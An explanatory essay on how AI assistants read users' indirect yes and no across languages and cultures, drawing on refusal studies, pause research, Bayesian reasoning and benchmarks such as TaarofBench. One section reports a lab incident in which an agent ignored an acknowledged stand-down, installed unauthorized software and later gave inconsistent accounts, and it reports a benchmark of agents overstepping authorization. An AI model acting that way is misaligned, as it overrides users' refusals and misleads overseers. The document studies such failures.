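# Group conventions or individual habits: how AI systems should read a user's yes and no

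## How people say yes and no, and why the words alone do not settle it

People approve and refuse in many ways besides saying "yes" and "no", and the same reply can mean approval from one speaker and refusal from another. Linguists began studying these differences largely to help language learners, who can offend people by refusing in a second language the way they would in their first. The differences now also matter to builders of AI assistants, because an assistant that sends messages, makes bookings or spends money for a user often has to ask before it acts and then interpret the answer.

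Suppose an assistant has drafted a contract and asks its user whether to send it. The user replies, "I'll think about it." This may be an open answer, meaning that the user wants a day or two to decide, and the assistant should keep the draft and ask again later. It may also be a polite refusal, in which case a reminder would be a nuisance and the supplier should be told that the deal is off. The assistant should not send the contract now in either case. Sending it would be mistaken consent, which means treating a reply as approval when the user meant it as a refusal or as no answer at all. The opposite error is mistaken refusal, which means treating a reply as a no when the user meant to approve.

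The correct reading of a yes or no depends on a conversational convention, a regular way of expressing something, such as approval or refusal, that a listener must know to understand the speaker. Conventions differ between communities, and people within a community differ too.

### Refusing without a "no"

In an indirect refusal, the speaker turns something down without saying no, for example by giving an excuse, putting the matter off, agreeing weakly or keeping silent. *Refusals*, a teaching page from the language research centre CARLA, reproduces a classification that the linguists Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published in 1990. The classification counts "I refuse", "no" and "I can't" as direct refusals and sorts indirect ones into eleven families, including regret, excuses, offers of an alternative, promises for next time and statements of principle ("I never do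 business with friends"). "I'll think about it" is its example of postponement, which belongs to the avoidance family along with silence, jokes, changes of topic, hedges such as "I'm not sure" and repeating part of the request ("Monday?").

The kind of refusal that should worry a designer most is a vague or unenthusiastic yes. *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, a companion study by Takahashi and Beebe from 1987, contains an anecdote in which President Nixon asked the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, to limit textile exports to the United States. Sato answered "Zensho shimasu", which came across in English as "I'll take care of it", and Nixon was furious when nothing happened. From a Japanese politician, the phrase is a polite refusal. The study gives no source and dates the exchange to 1974, two years after Sato left office, so the story is better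 as an illustration than as history.

Their own data are stronger evidence. Twenty Japanese people writing in Japanese and twenty Americans writing in English completed twelve short scenes, each with a blank that only a refusal would fit. The scenes covered requests, invitations, offers and suggestions from people of higher, equal and lower status. The Americans refused directly about twice as often as the Japanese (4.1 times per person across the scenes, against 2.1), while the Japanese used avoidance almost three times as often (4.3 against 1.5). Excuses were the most common formula in both groups, with little difference between them (9.9 for the Japanese and 9.5 for the Americans). The unenthusiastic yes was rare in both, at 0.4 and 0.3.

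The parts of a refusal also came in a different order. To turn down a friend's dinner invitation, Americans typically opened with something positive, then expressed regret, then gave an excuse. Japanese respondents tended to begin with an apology and go straight to the excuse, and in the wider project their excuses were often vaguer. Software that relied on the first few words would therefore misread the American refusal more easily than the Japanese one, because the American refusal starts out sounding like a yes.

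Twenty people per group is a small sample, and people do not always say in conversation what they write in a questionnaire. The avoidance count combines postponement with silence and jokes, so it does not show how often people used "I'll think about it." Japanese speakers apologized more than Americans did to people of higher status and less to people of lower status. All the askers were human, so the study does not show where people would rank a machine in status.

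English speakers often answer each other's yes/no questions indirectly. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, cite early counts in which 13% of answers to yes/no questions in face-to-face and telephone conversation were indirect, and 27% in a task where one person gave another directions on a map. They then built a much larger collection, in which native English speakers, mostly American, replied in writing to everyday yes/no questions without using "yes" or "no". Five other people marked how the asker would take each reply, choosing from eight categories. All five agreed on 49% of the 34,268 question-and-answer pairs. Merging similar categories, such as "probably yes" and "yes", raised that to 71%.

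The questions were about pizza, weekends and flats, and the markers were guessing how the asker would interpret each reply, so the figures measure agreement among onlookers. They don't show how often the onlookers understood the speaker correctly, or how people approve a consequential action. Still, the markers were reading short exchanges in a language they all spoke, and for half of the exchanges they did not all choose the same kind of yes or no. "I'm not sure yet" was one of the most common replies they marked as neither yes nor no, while the 1990 classification lists "I'm not sure" as a way of refusing.

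### A "no" that is not final, and a "yes" that may mean no

People also say "no" without meaning it as final. In a ritual refusal, as in the Persian etiquette of taarof, politeness requires the speaker to decline at first. A host who takes that first "no" at face value leaves the guest hungry, and an assistant that does the same mistakenly treats its offer as declined. Offering again would address this, but people who meant their first "no" will resent it. An assistant that learned to discount "no" in general would be far more dangerous than one that occasionally takes a polite "no" literally.

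A bare "yes" or "no" is also unreliable as an answer to a negative question, such as "Don't you want it?" In some languages, "yes" normally means "I want it". In others it means "I don't want it", because the speaker is agreeing with the negative statement in the question.

| Answer to "Don't you want it?" | If "yes" affirms the positive statement | If "yes" confirms the negative statement |
|---|---|---|
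| "Yes" | I want it | I don't want it |
| "No" | I don't want it | I want it |

Linguists usually class English as a language where "yes" and "no" show whether the answer is positive or negative, and Japanese as one where they show agreement or disagreement with the question as worded, according to *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026). German and French have an extra word for rejecting a negative, *doch* and *si* respectively, so a German who answers "doch" to "Don't you want it?" does want it. Speakers often mix the two systems. Someone who disagrees can answer the English question "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no", and linguists have recorded both patterns within single languages, depending on the construction and the context.

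Language models also vary in how they use yes and no. Huang and colleagues asked eight models questions about moral stories in six languages and had them begin each reply with yes or no. They interpreted that word by a fixed rule, under which "yes" affirms the positive, and compared the result with what the whole sentence asserted. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Small changes in wording made a large difference. In English, the models' opening words followed the rule 99% of the time after "Don't you think...?" but only 22% of the time after questions like "Do you not agree...?"

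That experiment examined how models answer, and a model might interpret a user's answer better than it words its own. Even so, the rule "this user writes English, so yes means yes" seems unreliable when the question contains a negative. An assistant can avoid most of this problem because it writes its own questions and can phrase them without a negative, as in "Shall I send it?"

### The pause before an answer

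Silence is one of the avoidance strategies, and the one researchers have studied most for patterns that all languages share. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) tested anthropologists' reports that the timing of conversation differs greatly between cultures. They timed responses to yes/no questions in video recordings of natural conversation in ten languages, some spoken in small indigenous communities and others worldwide. In every language, people avoided talking over each other and kept silences short.

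The average response came 208 milliseconds after the question. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at about 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at about 469, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a later review. People confirmed faster than they disconfirmed in every language, so a slow answer is a weak sign of a "no", but what counts as slow varies by language. Analysts who judged the recordings by the rhythm of each conversation put an on-time answer at 36 milliseconds for Japanese speakers and 200 for Danish speakers, according to National Geographic's *Pregnant pauses and rapid-fire*.

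Ten languages do not cover the whole range of response times. In Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, the gap between question and answer averaged 0.75 seconds over 62 exchanges. *Expanded transition spaces* reports this figure but warns that differences in method rule out a direct comparison with the ten languages.

For interpreting a reply, though, how listeners interpret a pause matters more than how long speakers usually pause. In *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence*, Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011) altered telephone conversations between friends to put a silence of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds before the response to a request or an assessment. Native speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese, each in their home country, rated how willing the respondent seemed or how much they seemed to agree. Longer silences lowered the ratings in all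 three groups. The groups also differed in their average ratings, which Roberts and colleagues take as a sign of different expectations about agreement.

The Japanese listeners were the most tolerant of a long pause and the Italians the least. This is a little surprising, because Japanese speakers had been the quickest to answer in the ten-language study. How quickly they usually answer would not have predicted how they judged a pause.

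All of this is about speech, so a voice assistant might use it if it can tell hesitation from a bad connection. In a text chat, a 600-millisecond delay is too short to mean anything, and a six-hour silence may mean that the user is refusing or that they are in a long meeting.

### Putting the evidence together

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In words, the probability that this reply is a refusal equals the share of refusals that take this form, times the share of replies that are refusals, divided by the share of all replies that take this form. Write R for "this reply is a refusal" and w for the reply itself, including any pause before it. P(R | w) is then the probability of R given w:

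P(R | w) = P(w | R) × P(R) / [P(w | R) × P(R) + P(w | not R) × P(not R)]

Information about a user's group can change the estimate of P(R), because people of one background may refuse this sort of request more often than people of another. It can also change the estimates of P(w | R) and P(w | not R), which are how often people use this wording when they are refusing and when they are not. Conversational conventions are group differences of this second kind.

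As a hypothetical example, suppose "I'll think about it" never means approval, only a refusal or an open answer, and that refusals and open answers are equally common overall. In one community, people phrase 30% of refusals and 10% of open answers this way, so the reply is a refusal with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. In another community, the shares are 5% and 20%, so the same reply is a refusal with probability 20%.

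Those two results are examples of a group prior: the probability a system gives to each reading of a reply because of the user's presumed language, locale or background, before it knows the user. (Statisticians would normally keep the word "prior" for P(R). Here it means prior to any knowledge of the person.)

Knowledge of the individual user enters the formula in the same places. Suppose the user belongs to the first community, but the assistant has learned from months of her replies that she says a flat no when she means no, and that only 2% of her refusals take the form "I'll think about it". With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that "I'll think about it" is a refusal drops from 75% to about 17%. This is individual adaptation, which means changing how a system reads a user's replies based on what that user's earlier replies turned out to mean. It requires a history of replies,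 and the period when a system has little or none is called the cold start.

The refusal studies supply little of what we need to apply the formula. Every blank in Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire called for a refusal, so their counts help us estimate P(w | R) but not P(w | not R), which depends on how often people hedge and then agree. Japanese refusals contained almost three times as much avoidance as American ones, but that does not make a Japanese speaker's hedge three times as likely to be a refusal. If Japanese speakers also hedge more before saying yes, their hedges could even be weaker evidence of refusal than the same hedges from Americans.

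A system also has to infer the user's group from cues such as language, locale setting, name, spelling or stated nationality. Suppose that, after reading the message, the assistant is 60% sure that its user belongs to the first invented community and assigns the remaining 40% to the second. The probability of a refusal is then 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 20%, or 53%, which is close to even odds.

Existing work offers little help with finer distinctions. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 publications on culture in language technology and found that most dataset work relied on standard languages or country boundaries. They list dozens of resources on values but only three on communicative goals, a category that covers requests and apologies and would presumably include refusals.

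People who accept all of this can still disagree about what an assistant should do. Some think it should interpret a new user's replies by what is usual among speakers of the same language or people of the same background. Others think it should learn how each user says yes and no from that user's own replies, because they think people within a group differ too much for the group to be a safe guide. A third view is that the assistant should start with what is usual in the group and let the user's own replies outweigh it as they accumulate. A fourth is that when a reply is unclear and the action matters, the assistant should ask instead of inferring.

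## When an AI agent takes an indirect refusal as consent

Mistaken consent has already done damage in at least one working system. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six AI agents in its daily work. The main agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled everyday operations and could run commands on the lab's system without anyone checking them first. Another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the main agent's work.

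The head of the lab found a tool for software developers and asked both agents to evaluate it. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had checked the security risks and that the lab had no clear need for the tool, and the head of the lab agreed to leave it. The reviewing agent then told the main agent in writing to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

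About six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked in English whether the agent had any insights from the day. It gave three, including that the tool would fix the lab's configuration problems. He answered "continué", which in his own mix of Spanish and English is a filler meaning "keep talking". The agent said in Spanish that "with your approval" it would install the tool, and ran the first installation command in the same turn, before he could object.

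He noticed within minutes and told the agent to stop, which it did. By then it had installed 107 unauthorized components and overwritten the registry of the system's skills (its add-on tools), so the 17 skills the lab had been using were no longer listed. The lab found only part of the damage in a routine review the next day and found the rest three days after the incident.

### One word from one speaker

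This is a single case, reported by the laboratory involved. Cuadros built and ran the system and took part in the incident himself, which the paper lists as a competing interest. System logs record what the agent did and when, but the only evidence for what "continué" meant is the speaker's account and his earlier use of the word.

The agent also had conflicting instructions to ask first about anything uncertain and to try to figure things out before asking, and no rule covered installing software. With narrower permissions, its actions might never have depended on how it interpreted one word.

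"Continué" was not a refusal either. The agent had offered some observations without asking for permission, so the word did not answer any question about installing the tool. The actual refusal had come six hours earlier, in plain language. The incident still counts as mistaken consent because the agent took the word as approval. Cuadros and Maiga accept that the word was ambiguous in context and that someone could have taken it as a mild endorsement.

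Knowing how Spanish speakers in general use "continué" probably wouldn't have helped the agent. In standard spelling, it means "I continued", and the polite command is "continúe", but people often misplace accents in chat, so the agent was presumably right to take it as "continue". It still needed to know whether the man wanted it to continue talking or to continue with the plan, and Spanish speakers use the command both ways, much as English speakers use "go on". The agent could have learned that he used the word as a filler only from his own habits.

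An example with invented numbers shows how much this would have mattered. Suppose that, after the stand-down, the odds that the head of the lab wanted the tool installed were 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Suppose also that Spanish speakers say "continúe" three times as often when they approve of a plan as when they don't. Under Bayes' rule, a system that relied on this group convention would multiply the earlier odds by three and arrive at 3 to 9, or 25%. But this speaker says the word whether or not he approves, so it carries no information about his approval and the probability stays at 10%.

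Suppose the agent ignores the earlier stand-down and starts from even odds that the user approves. The group convention then gives a 75% chance of approval, and the speaker's own convention gives 50%. With these numbers, ignoring the stand-down does more harm than applying the wrong convention. If the agent takes the stand-down into account, approval is unlikely even under the group convention.

It's less clear that the agent would have used a record of his habits if it had one. The agent had been running continuously for about two weeks, and the lab's message logs contained examples of how he usually talked. Cuadros and Maiga don't report how often he had said "continué" in that time, or whether those messages were still in the text the model was processing when it replied. The case is a good argument that the speaker's habits were the relevant information, but much weaker evidence that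 an agent with access to them would have read him correctly.

### Taking the words literally

An agent can wrongly conclude that a user has consented because it takes a polite reply literally, is biased towards finishing its task, treats silence or a change of topic as agreement, or loses track of an earlier no. Researchers have measured literal reading in language tests. The Cincinnati incident is a documented case of both a bias towards action and an earlier no that did not hold. The idea that agents treat silence as agreement is still conjecture.

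Older tests of how well language models understand indirect answers are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Louis and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on part of their collection of English replies and tested it on the rest. The model had to sort each reply into one of four categories: yes, no, yes with conditions, or neither yes nor no. It was right 88% of the time when it was trained on replies from the same everyday situations, and 82% of the time in the hardest situation it was not trained on.

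A version that was given the reply without the question got 82% right. That is high, but the errors show why a list of positive and negative phrases isn't enough. "I have plenty of energy" sounds like a yes, and this version labelled it as one, but it was a reply to "Do you need a nap?" and meant no.

The overall scores also hide how poorly the best model recognizes replies that are neither yes nor no. Louis and colleagues report an F1 score for each category, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct. The best model scored about 0.90 for yes and 0.89 for no, but only 0.29 for replies that were neither. "I'll think about it" belongs in that last category when the speaker really is still thinking. An agent that can't recognize such replies will treat some of them as permission.

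In *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages*, Wang, Hossain and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in eight other languages. They took yes/no questions and indirect answers from sources such as phone calls, tweets and a newspaper, and native speakers labelled each answer as yes, no or neither. The test sets held 300 pairs for most languages and 600 for Chinese and Turkish. They trained a multilingual model on English examples and examples they had gathered automatically in other languages. Its best F1 scores ranged from 0.49 for Hindi and Spanish to 0.63 for Korean.

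| Language | Of the answers the model labelled yes, share that were yes | Share of yes answers it found | Share of no answers it found | Share of "neither" answers it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 53% | 66% | 50% | 3% |
| Korean | 68% | 88% | 67% | 11% |
| Chinese | 56% | 69% | 68% | 31% |
| Bangla | 53% | 64% | 60% | 42% |
| Turkish | 65% | 83% | 69% | 18% |
| Spanish | 55% | 71% | 32% | 29% |
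| Nepali | 69% | 77% | 69% | 18% |
| Persian | 60% | 80% | 58% | 19% |

In every language, the model correctly identified a larger share of the yes answers than of the no answers, although the gap in Chinese was only one percentage point. An agent that acted whenever the model labeled an answer "yes" would have acted without a yes between 31% and 47% of the time, depending on the language. The Spanish figure for no answers looks especially bad, but it is based on only about 30 answers.

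These were questions about facts, opinions and everyday plans ("Do you live near the airport?"), and people may answer differently when someone asks to act on their behalf. The labels are also too coarse for approvals, because Wang and colleagues counted a conditional yes as a yes. "Yes, if the lawyer agrees" would fall in the same category as "Absolutely!", but an agent waiting to send a contract has to tell them apart.

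Models have improved a lot since then, and more recent research has compared them with people. For *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 240 short scenes in pairs. Both scenes in a pair contain the same sentence, which is meant literally in one and means something else in the other. For example, "It's nice outside" is plain information when a husband is answering a question about the weather, but it is a suggestion to go out when his wife says it to him after he has spent the day on the sofa. Twelve models and 52 Koreans aged 20 to 30 chose from four options to identify what the speaker was doing.

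| | Sentence meant literally | Sentence meant indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 58% |

GPT-4 did better than people on literal sentences and much worse on indirect ones, as you'd expect from a model that favours literal readings. Ten of the other eleven models also did worse on the indirect sentences, and the exception was Claude 3 Opus. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't measure current agents.

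The study also had no category for refusals. Its indirect sentences were hints that the speaker wanted something done, promises, and expressions of feeling. The item closest to a refusal was "It's sold out", which a member of staff says to people queuing outside a restaurant. According to the answer key, this is a suggestion to go elsewhere, but all 52 participants, who were native speakers, and all twelve models chose "providing information". The key may be wrong, because the sentence both informs the customers and turns them away. An excuse such as "I have a meeting then" also gives information and refuses, and an agent that registers only the information will miss the refusal.

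One newer test explicitly includes indirect refusals, but it examines whether a model can produce them. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) gave a small Japanese model (1.5 billion parameters) a scene and compared how likely it was to continue with a suitable refusal or an unsuitable one, such as a blunt "no" where politeness called for something softer. Braun tested only this model and wrote the 56 refusal items himself.

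Braun's result shows that a classifier's accuracy can overstate what a model has learned. A simple classifier could distinguish the two versions of each scene from the model's internal activity with 95% accuracy, but this was weak evidence that the model had learned when Japanese speakers refuse indirectly. When Braun switched the scene, the model changed its preferred continuation on only 43% of the refusal items, compared with 93% of the items on honorifics. He concluded that the 95% was an artefact of his items, which mixed up politeness with the length of the continuation. Even a good result would have had limited bearing on mistaken consent, since a model might write a graceful refusal and still fail to recognize one from a user.

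A more direct test would be to collect people's replies to an agent that asks for approval, then ask them what they meant. None of these four studies did that. They give good reason to think that models can take indirect language too literally, but they don't measure how often a current agent would misread a real user's refusal.

### Leaning towards finishing the task

In Cincinnati, the agent interpreted an ambiguous word as permission to act. Cuadros and Maiga think it gave more weight to its general instruction to be resourceful than to the specific instruction not to install the tool, perhaps because the enthusiastic thread had made installing it seem more urgent. They present this as a description of the behaviour and don't claim to know what happened inside the model.

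The agent's own explanations are of little use here. When the head of the lab questioned it afterwards, it confessed at length that it had been looking for a simple "go ahead" and had read his reply in the most favourable way. Earlier, it had described the same events to the reviewing agent as an installation that failed because some software was missing. The way someone asked seems to have influenced which account it gave. The logs are better evidence because they show that the agent referred to the user's approval and started installing before he had a chance to give it.

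Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions and turned them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. Each task comes with a list of actions the user has not authorized. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts on the forum from the user's account. Zhang and colleagues ran four models on every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs. The agents took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and framework.

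A drive to finish the job fits these results only loosely, because combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep more often. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of their tasks, yet GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 15.4% of its runs and GLM 5.3 in 23.7%. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce overstepping, as the overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and contacted the user at some point. In 214 of those, or 68%, it first contacted the user after its first unauthorized action. Similarly, the agent in Cincinnati mentioned approval only as it was starting to act. Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues caution that this is an association and that studies with real people would have to establish whether asking causes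 the difference.

But none of these agents had to interpret a reluctant or evasive human. Another language model played the user, and it was instructed to refuse unauthorized actions "briefly" and told "Do not soften". It also had to give an explicit refusal whenever an agent bundled an acceptable proposal with an unacceptable one, so that the agent could not take a yes to one part as a yes to the other. The model may not have followed its instructions perfectly, but they were clearly meant to produce plain refusals, not indirect ones.

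The 19.2% therefore measures how often agents act without permission, mostly without asking for it first, rather than how often they misread an answer. A simulated user who replied "hmm, maybe leave that for now" would be a harder test, and agents probably wouldn't recognize such refusals more easily than a flat "don't".

### Silence, and a no that does not last

Treating silence or a change of topic as agreement is the most speculative of these routes, but it's easy to imagine. An agent writes, "I'll send the contract this afternoon unless you object", and the user is in a meeting until five. Or the user responds by asking about flights, and the agent, having heard no objection, looks up flights and sends the contract too. Since silence and a change of topic can both be refusals, the agent could be acting against a refusal as well as without an answer.

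The Cincinnati report contains no such case, though, and the authorization benchmark can't produce one where the user stays silent, because its simulated user replies whenever an agent makes contact. Until somebody tests agents with users who don't answer, we can only guess how often this happens. A user can agree in advance that silence means yes, for example for routine calendar changes, but then the approval comes from that agreement rather than from anything the agent infers from the silence.

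We have firmer evidence that an earlier refusal can fail to hold. The agent in Cincinnati acknowledged the stand-down and acted against it six hours later. It may not have forgotten the stand-down, because it later claimed that the new thread had made it out of date. That account is unreliable for the reasons given above, and we can't tell from the logs whether the agent lost track of the refusal or overruled it. A reminder might help an agent that had lost track of the refusal, but it would do little for one that was prepared to overrule it.

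Cuadros and Maiga recommend a remedy that would work in both cases, which is for the software to block any action the user has refused, whatever the agent concludes from the conversation. But people change their minds. One of the pressures that Zhang and colleagues built into their tasks is an old instruction that still seems to apply after the circumstances have changed. A system that enforced every no indefinitely would sometimes hold users to decisions they had abandoned, which is a form of mistaken refusal.

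In this incident, that would have been a minor inconvenience. The head of the lab could have lifted the block with one message, while the unwanted installation led to three days of incomplete repairs. But if the agent decides whether the user has lifted the block by interpreting casual conversation, it could take "continué" as permission, and the block would have achieved nothing. Lifting the block has to require something clearer than the agent's reading of an ambiguous remark.

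The block should also apply only to the action. After a no, an agent can still mention the tool again when there is new information, as long as it waits for the user to accept before using it. A host can similarly repeat an offer after a ritual refusal.

### Waiting for a literal "no"

The refusal studies suggest that an agent would go badly wrong if it announced its plans and went ahead unless the user said no. Over Takahashi and Beebe's twelve scenes, the Americans averaged only 4.1 direct refusals each and the Japanese 2.1. Even if no one used two direct refusals in the same scene, about two-thirds of the American refusals and more than four-fifths of the Japanese ones contained none. The share without the word "no" must be at least as high, because the direct category also includes "I can't".

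So an agent that waited for a literal no would have taken most of these refusals as consent, in either language. The American figure is also high. Suppose an American company tested such an agent only on American users because it assumed that indirect refusals were mainly a problem in Japan. If those users refused the agent the way Americans refused people on this questionnaire, the product would still override most of their written refusals. But people may be blunter with software, since they have no need to spare its feelings.

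People don't usually need the word "no" to understand each other. In the English collection from 2020, at least three of the five readers chose the same label for 92% of the indirect replies. The Korean participants identified the point of an indirect sentence 80% of the time. Neither figure comes from refusals of consequential requests, and both leave a fair amount of room for misunderstanding. Still, someone who tells an assistant "I'm already over budget this month" can reasonably expect it to drop the purchase. A system that insisted on a "no" would require users to be more direct than many of them are with other people.

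The opposite rule is to act only after an explicit yes. This protects much better against mistaken consent but requires more questions. Louis and colleagues looked at what the next speaker said after yes/no questions in film dialogue. In 6,327 exchanges, only 53% of the replies contained a direct answer such as "yes", "no", "maybe" or "okay". If users talked like film characters, an agent would have to follow up on nearly half of its questions. That is probably an overestimate, because scriptwriters try to avoid dull dialogue and the next line in a film isn't always an answer.

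Even an explicit yes depends on convention. The simulated user in the authorization benchmark approves some proposals by saying "go ahead," which most designers would presumably accept. "Continue" means nearly the same thing, but a rule that counted it as approval would have let the Cincinnati agent install the tool. Leaving it off the list of approvals would solve the problem for this user, but the agent would then miss approval from people who say "continue" when they mean yes.

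The agent could have avoided the difficulty by asking first. If approval counts only when it answers a question that names the action, such as "Shall I install this tool?", then "continué" could not have counted as approval of the installation, because the agent had not asked.

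## The case for starting from group conventions

An agent that names the action and asks first still has to interpret the answer. If a new user responds to "Shall I send the contract?" with "I'll think about it", the agent has no earlier replies from that user to compare it with. Supporters of group conventions say it should rely on the user's language or background. They argue that such phrases have a definite meaning only within some community, and that a system that ignores the user's community will apply another's conventions.

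### A convention needs a community

The first argument draws on the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) explained conventions as solutions to coordination problems, where people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do it. Drivers, for instance, have to keep to the same side of the road, but left and right work equally well. For Lewis, a pattern of behavior is a convention if people in a population follow it, expect each other to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do.

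A polite "I'll think about it" fits this account. Someone can use it to refuse only if listeners will take it as a refusal, and listeners have reason to do that only if people use it that way. Another community could refuse with excuses and keep "I'll think about it" for real hesitation. Members of each community would understand one another, but an outsider couldn't tell from the words alone which practice a community followed.

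*Communicate to Play* (White, Pandey and Pan, 2024) gives a simpler example. A British speaker may use "boot" to mean the storage space at the back of a car, while an American is likely to think of a shoe. Knowing that the speaker is British will help the American more than thinking harder about the word.

This argument doesn't show that the relevant community is a country or a language. A family or an office can have conventions too, and the Cincinnati agent needed to know how one man used "continué". Supporters can accept this and still point out that, at the first message, language and locale may be the only evidence the system has.

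### No default is neutral

Even a system that knows nothing about a user has to make assumptions. To apply Bayes' rule, it must estimate how often people use a phrase when they are refusing and how often when they are not. Making the two estimates equal assumes that the phrase carries no information. In the invented example from the first section, "I'll think about it" was a refusal 75% of the time in one community and 20% of the time in the other. Equal estimates would give 50%, which is wrong for both.

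A language model in effect gets its estimates from the text it was trained on. Suppose nine-tenths of that text came from the second community and one-tenth from the first. The model would estimate that 7.5% of refusals and 19% of open answers take this form, and so would put the chance that such an answer is a refusal at about 28%. This is roughly right for the larger community but badly wrong for the smaller one. The system therefore applies the larger community's conventions to everyone, although nobody decided that it should.

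Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, examined what models assume about a user when they have no information. The models most often declined to guess the user's country. When they did name one, it was most often the United States (94% of the time for Qwen3-VL-32B). Yet when they had to give a measurement from a picture, they mostly used metric units rather than US customary ones. For prices, they overwhelmingly chose dollars.

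The models have defaults, but these don't all come from one country, and they don't always follow the most common usage in written text. In a large collection of web text, about 70% of speeds were in imperial units, yet the models preferred metric. This supports the claim that no default is neutral, but it suggests that defaults don't depend only on who dominates the training data.

Miao and colleagues also tested words with no single correct meaning, such as "evening" and "few". Telling Qwen3-VL-32B that the user was American changed 3.8% of its answers, while telling it the user was Chinese changed 1.5%. The margin of error for each country is about four percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance, though it would fit a Chinese-made model whose default is closer to Chinese usage. None of these tests involved approval or refusal.

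### Persian politeness as a test

The most detailed evidence about refusals comes from taarof, the Persian etiquette behind the ritual refusals described earlier. It also governs offers, gifts, compliments and bills. When a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time," the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who turns down food twice and accepts on the third offer.

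In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built TaarofBench to test whether language models behave like this at the right times. They collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references, wrote 150 role-play scenes and had GPT-4 produce two variants of each. The resulting 450 scenes cover 12 topics, including gifts, invitations and payment. Five native Persian speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and the social sciences reviewed them all.

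About 70% of the scenes call for taarof. In one, the model plays an employee whose boss gets up to pour some coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. In the rest, taarof would be out of place. For example, if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the CEO, declining could seem disrespectful. A model that refused every offer would therefore fail these scenes.

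The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. GPT-4 judged whether each response matched the expected behaviour, and it agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people each answered 30 of the scenes. Eleven were native speakers, 11 were heritage speakers, who had grown up around Persian without full immersion in it, and 11 had no Iranian background.

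| | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background, or slightly worse, on scenes that called for taarof. Their much higher scores on the other scenes may not reflect knowledge of Persian customs, because a model that was equally direct everywhere would also do well on those. Every scene in this version was explicitly set in Iran, so the models responded like outsiders even though they had been told the setting.

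General politeness did not make up for this. A separate politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them did what taarof required. The typical mistake was to accept an offer graciously when a native speaker would have declined it first. An instruction to "be polite" would probably not fix that mistake.

The benchmark may make taarof look more uniform than it is. In IBM's *New research reveals AI's cultural blindspots*, Gohari Sadr says the team kept only forms of taarof with broad consensus, because others vary by region, generation and individual. For example, telling someone to bring as many people as they like to a wedding is common in smaller cities but unusual in Tehran.

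### What language and country each add

For the scenes that call for taarof, Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tested a Persian translation and an English version that doesn't mention Iran. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost compared with the English version set in Iran.

| Model | In Persian | In English, no country named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +33.1 | little change |
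| DeepSeek V3 | +32.0 | little change |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +25.2 | little change |
| Llama 3 8B | +12.8 | −11.7 |
| Dorna | +11.0 | −4.5 |

Switching the conversation to Persian greatly changed the three larger models' scores, while naming the country had almost no effect. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% when the scenes were in Persian. It must already have learned a good deal about taarof in training, but naming Iran in an English prompt did little to bring that knowledge out. Even in Persian, it scored 13 points below the native speakers, who had answered in English.

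This result gives supporters a reason to want an explicit group prior. Without one, an assistant will probably apply English conventions to an Iranian who writes in English, whether or not that person follows them in English. Gohari Sadr told IBM that she would have expected the appropriate response to depend on the country, not the language of the prompt.

More recent models also have trouble applying what they know about a user's background. Miao and colleagues placed cues in conversations, such as the name of a French shop or a phone number in the French format. The models identified the country about 80% of the time from one cue and almost always from two, but they were much slower to switch to that country's units. Instructing them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap in the stronger models, though smaller ones still struggled.

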